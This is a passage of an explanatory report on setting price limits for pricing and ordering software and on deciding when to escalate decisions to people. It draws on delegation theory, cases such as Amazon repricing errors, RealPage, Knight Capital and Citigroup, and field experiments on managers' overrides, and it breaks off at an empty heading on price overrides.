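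Jia also considers an owner who knows the average of the software's ideal prices but not their distribution. To get the best result in the worst case, this owner should draw the ceiling at random from a suitable range, because no single pattern of demand is the worst one for every ceiling in that range. With a larger bias, the ceilings are lower, vary more and bind more often. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also arrives at random limits in a setting where the owner has no probabilities. These results depend on a very cautious standard. If the owner does know the distribution, drawing ceilings at random can't beat the best fixed ceiling. Jia acknowledges that legal caps are rarely set by literal lottery.

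### Limits also restrict what the software can learn

Holmström's agent knows the right answer from the start, but pricing software has to learn it from sales, and a limit can prevent that. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to make an effort to become informed. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule forbids choices close to the one the agent would make uninformed, which gives the agent a reason to become informed. The comparison with pricing is loose because software doesn't try to save effort, but in both cases the permitted choices affect how much the decision-maker learns.

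Sellers usually have minimum and maximum prices, and *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) treats the range between them as the range in which a seller experiments. Sellers experiment because they can't tell how sales respond to price without changing it. *Competitive Demand Learning* (2020) calls learning complete if a firm's price eventually converges to its target price, and incomplete otherwise. Economists have long asked whether sellers can achieve complete learning, and *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) traces the question through the work of Rothschild and of Easley and Kiefer.

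An algorithm that stays at its ceiling is a clear case of incomplete learning. In the earlier case, the software estimates an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 2, and the ceiling lowers its price from $30 to $25. The shop sells about 64 units a week at that price. Those sales fit an elasticity of 2 if the shop would sell 100 units at $20, but they fit an elasticity of 1.5 equally well if it would sell 89. If the software uses only the last six months of data, then after six months at the ceiling it has no sales at other prices that could show its estimate is wrong. The shop loses $40 a week for as long as this continues.

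A narrow price range slows the software's learning, even if the software rarely reaches the limits. The standard error, or typical error, of an elasticity estimate is roughly σ/(s√n), where σ is the random variation in weekly sales, s is the typical distance of the price from its average, both as fractions, and n is the number of weeks. Halving the range therefore quadruples the time needed to reach the same precision. For example, distinguishing an elasticity of 1.5 from one of 2 requires a standard error of about 0.25. If weekly sales vary by 15% for reasons unrelated to price, that takes 144 weeks when the price alternates between 5% above and 5% below its average, 36 weeks with changes of 10%, and nine weeks with changes of 20%.

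Experiments also cost money. Alternating between $18 and $22 earns the shop about $990 a week, $10 less than the best price does, so 36 weeks of it cost about $370. A shop stuck at $25 loses that much in a little over nine weeks. The shop can also keep its ceiling and still learn by charging $22.50 in some of the weeks when the ceiling binds. Jia's random ceilings would produce similar variation as a side effect.

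A limit can make the software's estimates worse if the system records the wrong price. Suppose the software calculates a price of $30 and a ceiling lowers it to $25, but the sales record shows 64 units sold at $30. Comparing this with 100 units sold at $20, the software estimates an elasticity of about 1.1 and next calculates a price of about $110. Customers won't see the error until someone raises or removes the ceiling. The system should store both the calculated price and the price customers paid, and use only the second to estimate demand.

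### Missing limits

In the spring of 2011 a researcher tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, and found two new copies on Amazon, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices and found that once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later the other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. Eisen's best guess was that the second seller didn't have the book and would have had to buy it from the first to fill an order.

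Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, every day. The price grows without end whenever this product is above 1. It peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the first seller's price fell to $106.23 and the second seller's followed to $134.97, so someone had evidently intervened. At 27% a day, the price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to the peak.

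A price ceiling at either shop would have stopped the rise. If the second seller had set a maximum of $200, its price would have reached that limit on the second day, and the first seller's would have stopped at $199.66. A rate limit would have been much less effective, since even a cap of 5% a day would have let the price reach about $1,600 after 51 days.

The loss was probably small, since an absurdly high price only drives customers away. An absurdly low price can do more damage because the stock can sell out before anyone notices. On 12 December 2014, between 7pm and 8pm, a fault in the repricer RepricerExpress caused goods on Amazon's UK site to sell for as little as a penny. Go2Games, a video games retailer, had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers paid £146.59, or about 1.3% of their value, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p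 glitch* (2014). One user complained of losing $15,000 of stock in 40 minutes, and some sellers lost up to about $30,000, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014).

Fortune attributes the prices to a self-reinforcing loop, but Channel 4 News said it was unclear two days later whether the company had identified the cause. In a statement published by ChannelX (2014), RepricerExpress's chief executive said that new prices were correct within about an hour of the first report and that restoring the old ones took a few hours more. Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders immediately. Sellers who kept their goods in Amazon's warehouses were worst placed, because staff there could dispatch an order before the seller had seen it.

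By January 2014 sellers could already set a suitable limit by entering a minimum and a maximum price for each product with Amazon, as EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Feature Helps Avoid Costly Pricing Errors* (2014) shows. But both this setting and Amazon's own check for likely pricing errors were optional. After the fault, the chief executive advised sellers not to switch off Amazon's alerts, which suggests that some had done so. From 14 January 2015 Amazon no longer let sellers opt out of all its price-error rules, according to RepricerExpress' *Additional Safety Measures to Avoid Amazon Pricing Errors*. Sellers who set no limits of their own now got Amazon's defaults.

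The default matters because entering limits is tedious. A reader of ChannelX complained that setting a minimum on thousands of existing listings would take weeks, although professional sellers could upload the minimums in a file. Where the limit is stored also matters, because a floor inside the repricing tool may fail along with the tool, while one in Amazon's system doesn't depend on the tool working.

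### Limits that are too tight

Uber accidentally tested a very low price ceiling on New Year's Eve 2014, when a technical fault switched off surge pricing across New York City from 1:24 to 1:50 in the morning, one of the busiest times of the year. Fares immediately fell from 2.7 times the normal level to normal. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, uses those 26 minutes to study what surge pricing does. Because the fault had nothing to do with demand, the outage is a fairer comparison than an ordinary quiet night would be.

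A few riders got a bargain and took all the available cars. Expected waiting times then rose steeply, and most people who requested a ride didn't get one. The researchers contrast this with the end of an Ariana Grande concert at Madison Square Garden in March 2015, when four times as many people as normal opened the app. Surge pricing was working and raised fares to as much as 1.8 times normal. The number of drivers nearby doubled at its peak, the share of requests that ended in a trip didn't change, and riders waited 2.6 minutes on average.

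Accounts differ on how bad the outage was. In their paper, Hall and colleagues write that most riders were "left without a ride at all", but the abstract on Uber's website reports that waits rose to eight minutes and 25% of requests went unfulfilled. Business Insider read the paper's chart as showing that Uber fulfilled fewer than 20% of requests, though it also gave the wrong starting time for the outage. The abstract's 25% may actually be the share of requests fulfilled, which would bring the three accounts much closer, but this is a guess.

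Two of the three authors worked for Uber. The third, Chris Nosko of the University of Chicago, received data from the company but no payment. The fault also destroyed the data on drivers, so the researchers could only infer that fewer of them were working. They judged the outcome by total economic benefit, regardless of who gets the rides. A critic of surge pricing might care more about people who can't afford 2.7 times the normal fare. The direction of the effect is still believable, because when riders far outnumber cars, a lower price can't give everyone a ride and gives drivers less reason to work.

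The outage is evidence against a ceiling at the normal fare, but it provides little evidence about looser ones. The emergency ceiling of 2.8 times the normal fare that Uber applied in New York a few weeks later wouldn't have changed a fare of 2.7 times normal. A permanent ceiling might also have different effects from a sudden failure, because drivers and riders would plan for it.

Limits can be wide enough for most of the year and too tight on the few days when the best price changes most. Suppose the shop in the running example keeps its price within 5% of $20, and the unit cost rises from $10 to $14. The best price is now $28, which would earn about $714 a week. The limit holds the price at $21, which earns about $635, so the shop loses 11% of its profit even though the software has calculated the best price correctly.

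### Limits that go out of date

The same cost increase is a more serious problem if someone entered the floor as a fixed number. At a cost of $14, the example item's old margin floor of $13.33 allows a loss of 67 cents per sale. A markdown to that floor would sell about 225 units a week and lose about $150. If the system recalculated the floor from the cost, it would rise to $18.67 ($14/0.75), and the shop would earn about $536 a week at that price.

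The outdated floor triggers no warning, because it now permits the price it should have blocked. An outdated ceiling, by contrast, binds more and more often. If costs rise by 3% a year, the best price for the example item rises from $20 to the $25 ceiling in under eight years. After that, the ceiling blocks correct prices every week.

A price floor calculated from recorded costs carries over any errors in the record, such as the clerk's entry of $1 instead of $10. A compromise is to base the floor on an average of recent costs. *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility* (Zang and Andrade, 2025) proposes such a rule for a market in computing time, with a floor price that follows average marginal costs over time.

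Suppose the shop averages the last 12 weekly cost figures. The same typing error in one week then lowers the average only to $9.25, and the floor to $12.33 instead of $1.33. But averaging also makes the floor respond more slowly to real cost changes. If the cost rises to $14, the floor takes two weeks to exceed the new cost and 12 weeks to reach $18.67. A shop whose costs jump suddenly should use a shorter average, or ask someone to confirm any large change in cost and then apply it at once.

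### Limits tied to the wrong reference

An anchored limit depends on a good reference price. Amazon compares sellers' prices with prices elsewhere and may remove the "buy box", the main purchase button, from an offer it considers too expensive. For the seller, this works like a soft limit with a penalty for exceeding it.

In early 2024 Amazon told a supplement brand that the competitive price for its $49.99 product was $29.99, according to Modern Retail's *Brands are running out of ways to combat false competitive pricing alerts* (2024). Daniel Lee, whose agency advises the brand, believes Amazon's system had matched the product with a different one because both descriptions contained "pre-workout". The two supplements came from different companies and had different formulas. Sellers also complained that Amazon compared packs of different sizes.

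The brand kept its price and lost the buy box, and its conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, fell by 25%. Cutting the price by $20 would almost certainly have lost it more money. If the margin on each sale is m, keeping the price leaves the brand 0.75m for every sale it used to make, while the cut leaves m − 20. Unless the lower price attracts many new customers, the cut is better only if m is above $80, which is impossible for a product that sells for $49.99. Lee said that the brand wouldn't make any money at $29.99.

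This is one agency's account of an unnamed client, and the mismatch is Lee's inference. Amazon replied that it couldn't verify the claims without specific cases, and that it had made no changes that would meaningfully increase the number of alerts. A former Amazon employee who now advises sellers told Modern Retail that there were "a ton of false positives", but he earns his living from such disputes and would see more of them than a typical seller.

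Even if the case is uncertain, the mechanism is important because a limit with a wrong reference does harm when the software is right, while a missing limit does harm only when the software makes a mistake. Suppose the shop requires the price of its $20 item to stay within 25% of a competitor's price, but mistakenly matches the item with a smaller pack that sells for $12. The permitted range is then $9 to $15. The software correctly calculates $20, the system lowers it to $15, and the shop loses $111 a week until somebody corrects the match.

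Matching products by barcode and pack size prevents most such errors. The system can also check the reference before using it. A competitor's price that is 40% lower, as in the supplement case, may be correct, but a mismatch is likely enough that a person should compare the two products before the limit takes effect.

### Limits that work in only one direction

The limits in RealPage's rent-setting software may have suited the landlords who used it. According to the US Department of Justice, one limit, called the "governor", softened rent decreases but not increases. The government's complaint of January 2025 accused RealPage and six landlords of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition (*United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, Federal Register, 2025). The department also alleged that the software used competitors'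 confidential data to set rents.

A small difference between the limits on rises and falls can keep a price high. Suppose the calculated price for the $20 item again alternates between $22 and $18, this time weekly, and the shop allows rises of up to 5% a week but falls of only 1%. The price goes to $21, $20.79, $21.83, $21.61 and $22, then keeps moving between $21.78 and $22. Customers pay about 9% more than the average calculated price of $20, although no weekly change looks suspicious. If $20 is the best price, the shop loses less than $10 a week. Customers bear almost all of the cost, so the shop has little reason to fix the limit if it looks only at its own profit.

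In delegation theory, a one-sided limit can be the right choice, such as a ceiling without a floor when the software's prices are too high. A limit on decreases suits software whose prices are too low, but it makes the error last longer if prices are already too high. One weak or strong week can be chance, so a landlord who defends slow decreases on that ground has the same reason to slow increases.

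Under the federal settlement, RealPage did not admit wrongdoing and pays no financial penalty (Real Estate News, 2025). The company said the agreement "provides resolution and clarity" for its customers. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

Several of its terms are rules about guardrails. Besides the symmetric, adjustable governor, Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*, a law firm's summary, lists these:

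- users must be able to let recommendations go below a floor to the same extent that they can exceed a ceiling;
- automatic acceptance of recommended rents must follow parameters that the user has set;
- the software may not lower a property's target number of leases in order to raise the recommended rent;
- RealPage may not require landlords to accept its recommendations.

Under other terms, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential information to calculate rents, and any confidential data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance.

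These rules remove the ratchet but don't determine how wide the limits should be. They also wouldn't correct a bias in the recommended rent, since a symmetric governor would let through a rent that is 5% too high just as it would a correct one. If shared information pushed rents up, the restrictions on data address that bias more directly.

The legal outcome is still unsettled. RealPage argues that the federal settlement makes several states' claims moot, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court approved a settlement of nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Courts have ruled differently on shared pricing software in general. Mondaq describes an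 appeal court's decision that a licence for non-binding price recommendations doesn't restrain trade, particularly if the recommendations don't use rivals' confidential data. These disputes mostly concern the use of rivals' confidential data and whether competitors acted together, so they provide little guidance on whether a single firm may limit its own price cuts more strictly than its price rises.

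## When should a decision be passed to a person?

A price floor or ceiling settles a case without anyone looking at it. A firm would rather have a person decide when the right answer depends on facts that aren't in the software's data. But every escalation takes someone's time and delays the decision, so the firm needs a rule for which cases are worth escalating.

### The break-even probability

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system, such as one that reads printed characters, should decline to answer. Under his "reject rule", the system declines when the probability of an error exceeds a threshold, which depends on how harmful an error would be compared with declining.

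The same reasoning works for prices and orders. Let q be the probability that a decision is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision stands, r the share of errors that a reviewer fixes, and C the cost of a review. If the software acts alone, the expected loss is qL. If it escalates, the expected cost is C + q(1 − r)L, because some errors get past the reviewer. Escalating is cheaper when

q × r × L > C, or q > C/(rL).

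Suppose a review costs $5, an error costs $200 and reviewers fix 80% of errors. Escalation is then worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 5/(0.8 × 200), or about 3.1%. The shop should therefore escalate a decision with a 4% chance of being wrong, even though the software is very likely right.

The threshold depends heavily on the loss. For the example item, which costs the shop $10 and sells best at $20, a price of $30 loses about $111 a week. The threshold is 5.6% if that error would last one week and 1.4% if it would last four. A price of $21 loses only $2.27 a week, so even when the price is certainly wrong, a $5 review isn't worth the money unless the error would last almost three weeks.

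The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision into a wrong one. If they turn 1% of correct decisions into $200 errors, the threshold rises from 3.1% to 4.3%. The formula also needs a realistic value of q. A shop can check its software's error estimates by collecting past decisions with an estimated 3% chance of error and counting how many were wrong.

### When reviewers are scarce

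The $5 covers the reviewer's time but leaves out the other cases the reviewer could have handled. In economists' standard model of this problem, set out in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000), ordinary workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and specialists deal with the exceptional or hard ones. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who said of his job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

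In their version of the model, each specialist supports n workers, where

h × n × (1 − z) = 1.

Here z is the share of problems that a worker solves alone, and h is the fraction of the specialist's time that each request takes, whether or not the specialist knows the answer. The left-hand side is the total time that all the requests take, and the 1 on the right is the specialist's whole working time.

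For pricing software, n can stand for the number of decisions a day. If a review takes five minutes of an eight-hour day, h is 1/96. One reviewer can then support 4,800 decisions a day if the software handles 98% of them alone, and 9,600 if it handles 99%.

Suppose a shop's software makes 5,000 decisions a day. The chance of an error is 20% in 60 of them, 5% in another 240, and 0.5% in the rest. If the software escalates every decision with an error chance above 3.1%, it escalates 300 cases, which take 25 hours to review. A single reviewer can handle only 96, so the shop should escalate the 60 riskiest cases and 36 of the 240. If a reviewer catches 80% of errors and each error costs $200, reviewing one more of the 240 would save $8 on average (5% × 80% × $200). The reviewer's time is therefore worth $8 a case instead of $5, and the threshold rises from 3.1% to 5%.

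A company can also use these numbers to decide how many reviewers to hire. A second and a third reviewer would each cost $480 a day (96 × $5) and save $768. A fourth would have only 12 cases left to review, worth $96 in total.

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model. They assume computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how much work people and AI can do together. If the AI knows about as much as an ordinary worker and can act on its own, the most knowledgeable people move to handling its exceptions. The least knowledgeable workers lose out, because they compete with the AI and get help from less capable specialists. If the AI knows as much as a specialist, it answers the workers' hard questions instead. Total output is higher when the AI is allowed to act alone than when it can only give advice, but the least knowledgeable workers benefit more from AI that only advises.

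This is an argument for retailers to give the exceptions to their best pricing staff. The model also gives a reason to doubt that an AI agent should approve them. In the model, no firm uses AI as both worker and specialist, because a second AI with the same knowledge can't solve any problem that the first couldn't.

But the model assumes that workers recognize the problems they can't solve, and this assumption fits pricing software badly. The software calculates a price for every item, including those it gets wrong, so the firm needs another way to tell which cases need attention. The model's results about AI are also theoretical. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* reports that early empirical research supports many of the theory's main implications, but that research is about how people organize their work.

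### Why most alerts are false

A common sign of trouble is an unusual number, such as daily sales more than three standard deviations from the forecast. The standard deviation measures how far sales typically stray from the forecast by chance. If this variation follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, an item with nothing wrong exceeds that limit on 0.27% of days, so a retailer that tests 100,000 items a day gets about 270 false alarms. If 20 items have real errors and the test detects 90% of them, 18 of the 288 alerts are real, or about 6%.

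Reviewing 288 alerts at five minutes each takes 24 hours. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer can check 96 of them and, if they are picked at random, will find on average only six of the 18 real errors.

A 6% share is above the 3.1% threshold, so reviewing all 288 alerts saves money on average. But many of the alerts near the alert threshold aren't worth reviewing. The table compares three alert thresholds, using the same costs as before and assuming that every real error moves sales by the same amount.

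| Alert threshold | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share real | Net saving a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 270 | 18.0 | 6% | $1,440 |
| 3.5 standard deviations | 47 | 15.7 | 25% | $2,190 |
| 4 standard deviations | 6 | 12.2 | 66% | $1,860 |

Raising the alert threshold from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations removes about 226 alerts, only about 1% of them real. Raising it to 4 removes too many real alerts. Real sales data usually contain more extreme days than the normal distribution predicts, so a shop should count its own false alarms before it chooses a threshold. Control charts, which track a number over time, can also combine evidence from several days.

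The table assumes, optimistically, that reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see, however many false alarms surround them. When 94% of alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses every alert without reading it is right 94% of the time. If false alarms cut that share of errors fixed to 40%, the 288 reviews save $1,440 a day, exactly what they cost.

### What should trigger an escalation

The simplest trigger is the size of the change, such as any price move above 10%. It needs no estimate of the probability of error, and it catches misplaced decimal points. But it ignores sales volume. For two $20 items whose sales don't change, a 10% trigger would escalate a 40% rise on the one that sells one unit a week, which costs customers an extra $8 a week, but would miss a 4% rise on the one that sells 5,000 units a week, which costs them an extra $4,000.

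A trigger can also depend on how uncertain the software's estimate is. Suppose the software estimates an elasticity of 1.5 for the example item and calculates a price of $30. With a standard error of 0.1, the true elasticity probably lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the best price between about $24 and $43. With a standard error of 0.25, the elasticity probably lies between 1 and 2, and the best price could be anything from $20 upwards. The second estimate needs a person's attention more. However, the standard error measures only the uncertainty that the model includes. If a clerk has entered the wrong unit cost, the price will be wrong even if the standard error is small.

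Novelty triggers pass a decision to a person when the case is unlike those in the model's data, such as a new product, a price the shop has never charged or the first week of a heatwave. They are useful because a model's estimate of its uncertainty is least reliable where it has few examples. Alibaba's pricing model was less accurate on large price changes, which were rare in its records.

The formula q × r × L combines these considerations into the amount of money a review is expected to save. A shop that can estimate this amount, even roughly, should review the cases with the largest amounts first. It should also give reviewers a few randomly chosen cases that met none of the triggers, because otherwise it can't estimate how many errors the triggers miss.

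### Who answers, by when, and what happens meanwhile

An escalation is useful only if it reaches someone who understands the case and has the authority to change the decision. A message to a whole department often fails to do this, because each recipient can assume that a colleague will respond. It is safer to send the case to a named person, and to pass it to a named substitute if that person hasn't answered by a deadline. The faster the loss grows, the shorter the deadline should be.

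While a case waits for a person's decision, the system should default to the choice with the lower expected loss, which isn't always the old price. Suppose the recorded unit cost of the example item jumps from $10 to $14 and the software calculates a price of $28. If the cost increase is real, keeping the price at $20 loses the shop about $114 a week. If the record contains a typing error, charging $28 loses about $82 a week. The new price is therefore the better default unless the chance of a typing error is above about 58%.

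With orders, the system can compromise by placing part of the order and holding the rest for review. Suppose the software proposes ordering 300 units instead of the usual 85, and the shop has 55 left. If the default is to order nothing, the shop runs out in under four days and loses about $450 of margin by the end of the week. The system could instead order the usual 85 and hold the other 215 until someone has checked the request.

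Grouping alerts also saves time. If a faulty cost file changes the prices of 200 items, reviewing each one separately takes almost 17 hours, while reviewing a single alert that names the file might take five minutes. But the reviewer can then approve all 200 prices with one click, so a grouped alert should show the total amount of money involved and the most extreme cases.

### Knight Capital and the unread emails

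Retailers rarely publish what happened to their alerts, but financial regulators have described two trading failures in detail. Trading is much faster than retail. Software at Knight Capital, a US broker, made about 1,500 trades a second when it failed, while many shops change prices once a day or less. A broker can usually stop trading for an hour without much harm, but a shop that stops ordering eventually runs out of stock. An unnoticed retail error is also more likely to last for weeks. The two cases show how escalation can fail but not how often it works, because they became known through their failures.

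*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the broker Knight lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders without checking how many shares it had already traded. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

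Knight had warnings well before the losses began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the order-routing software and the error "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old code. The staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and the employees generally didn't read them. No specific person was required to respond, and the system went ahead without a response.

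Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unexpected trades, but it hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so the limit didn't stop the trading. The main monitoring screen displayed positions without their limits, so employees had to remember them. The screen sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up when the market opened. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

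Knight's default during the investigation was therefore to keep trading, which lost about $10 million a minute. Suppose disconnecting for 45 minutes would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business. Disconnecting would then have been the better choice whenever the chance of a failure this large was above about 0.2%. A firm can do this calculation in advance and write the answer into its instructions, so employees don't have to work it out during a crisis.

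Knight had made an earlier mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure, in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule, known as 15c3-5, covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires them to have controls reasonably designed to:

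- reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital threshold;
- reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates;
- restrict trading systems to people whom the firm has approved;
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

The firm must manage these controls directly and exclusively, with a narrow exception that lets it assign certain regulatory checks to another broker. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

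The first two requirements are hard limits, so a warning that a trader can dismiss doesn't meet them. The rule leaves the numbers to each firm and doesn't set out who must respond to an alert or how quickly. But it includes a general duty to manage the risks of trading, and the SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

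### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) investigated.

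The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader didn't see the mistake. A field on the screen normally showed the order's value, which is the number of units times the price of the share index. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and continued. A blank field or an error message would have been much safer than a substitute value that could be mistaken for a real one.

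A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without reading the whole list. One warning was that the order's total value exceeded a soft limit of $100 million, but it didn't show the total because of the missing price data.

A clearer summary might not have been enough. The next window did show the value of what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" even though this was over 3,000 times the intended amount.

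The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) suggests one reason traders dismiss genuine warnings. In a smaller incident in November 2020, another trader closed a genuine warning in the same system and explained that traders often got this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months before that incident, Citigroup's internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft limits were appropriate. The company could have used a log of overrides to find which warnings traders always dismissed, and removed those warnings or turned them into hard limits.

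The hard limits blocked $248 billion of the order by stopping 58 of its 349 share orders. The main limit was $2 billion for each company's shares, so an order for 349 companies could in theory reach $698 billion without breaking it. Citigroup later reduced this limit to $250 million, which would still allow $87 billion. Only a limit on the order's total value closes this gap. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The London desk got the same limit 11 days after the incident.

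The people who were supposed to monitor the trades didn't stop any of them. The responsible team was on leave, and another desk was covering. Within seconds, that desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but it didn't escalate them. It was busy with clients asking why the market was falling, and it phoned other trading desks to find the cause. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

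Citigroup had struggled with related alerts before, too. In May 2018 a client asked it to buy and sell the same block of shares at the same closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for being too large. The monitoring tool didn't link the two rejections or rank alerts by value, so staff dealt with them in sequence. They resubmitted part of the purchase and noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction ended. The company lost $2.7 million, according to the PRA.

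In 2022 the Citigroup trader eventually caught the mistake. At 9:07, 11 minutes after sending the order, the trader looked at a different screen, expecting the desk's position to be about $1.1 billion. It showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing rapidly. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

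Automatic controls had blocked or suspended all but about $25 billion of the $444 billion. One control, which suspended trading in a company's shares if their price moved by 15%, could have stopped more. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% at the start of the COVID pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since.

Of the 284 orders that reached the trading algorithm, 283 had begun to trade before the trader cancelled, including many that the controls suspended partway. Total sales still came to only $1.4 billion, partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. It was designed to get a good average price, but it also limited the rate of sales, which gave the trader time to notice the error. A retailer can create the same delay by changing a price in a few stores first, or by splitting an unusually large order into several deliveries that it can still cancel.

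## Do people improve the decision when they step in?

The break-even formula for escalation assumed that reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see. Few firms can know their own figure, because when a manager overrides a price, the firm learns what the new price earned but not what the software's price would have earned. The most convincing studies address this by blocking overrides at random. On average, overrides lowered profit in some studies and raised it in others, so a firm needs to know which overrides to allow.

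### Overrides of forecasts and orders

Forecasts are easier to check than prices, because a firm can compare both the software's forecast and the person's with what customers later bought. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied supply-chain companies in which planners adjusted forecasts produced by software. The adjustments were meant to allow for exceptional circumstances. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve the forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as a general bias towards optimism. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, cite the study as a case in which only large adjustments helped.

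A later analysis by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to do harm, while reductions usually helped, especially large ones.

These results are a reason to set limits on people as well as software. If a planner raises the weekly forecast for the $20 example item from 100 units to 150, the shop spends an extra $500 on stock. The shop could let planners lower forecasts freely but ask for a second opinion on any increase above 20%. It could also refuse adjustments of 2% or 3%, which take time and probably don't help.

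Store managers change orders as well as forecasts. Van Donselaar and co-authors found in 2010 that managers often modified the orders an automated replenishment system recommended, according to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022). *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a survey of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, cites the same study and notes that users may do this when they think the algorithm ignores relevant costs or information. Suppose the software schedules a large delivery for Saturday, when the staff are too busy to unpack it, and the manager moves it to Tuesday every week. The shop should add the cost of Saturday labour to the software's calculation, since moving the escalation threshold wouldn't help. With that cost included, the manager has no reason to intervene.

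The evidence on profit comes mainly from two field experiments in car parts. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides significantly reduced profit overall, but merchants did better than the tool on growth-stage products, which have little sales history, and worse on mature and declining ones.

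Five years later, a larger experiment gave the opposite average result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) compared full automation at a US spare-parts chain with letting merchants change the forecasts used by the inventory algorithm. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% on average. The experiment covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers and involved 24 merchants. The gains were largest for products with high margins, short sales histories or large suppliers.

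New products can't easily explain the whole gain. Only 521 products, or 3% of the sample, were in the growth stage. If they earned the same average profit as the rest, their profit would have had to rise by about 165% to account for the gain on their own. The merchants therefore almost certainly helped with established products too.

The two opposite results more likely come from what the merchants were allowed to change. In 2020 they replaced the tool's decision, while in 2025 they corrected its forecast and the algorithm still calculated the stock. Neither experiment compared the two arrangements directly, but other evidence favours the second. In eight experiments, Flicker (2025) converted managers' forecasts into orders with a method that corrects for their biases, and these orders performed better than both the managers' own and an algorithm's. The same idea applies to prices. According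 to an article from Simon Business School, a pricing algorithm has no way to measure what an Airbnb host's time is worth, so the host should enter that value.

Both car-parts experiments suggest a lower escalation threshold for new products. If reviewers fix 80% of errors on new products but only 30% on established ones, the break-even probability, at the same costs as before, is 3.1% for new products and 8.3% for established ones. If reviewers do more harm than good on established products, reviewing those products isn't worthwhile at any threshold.

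### Overrides of prices

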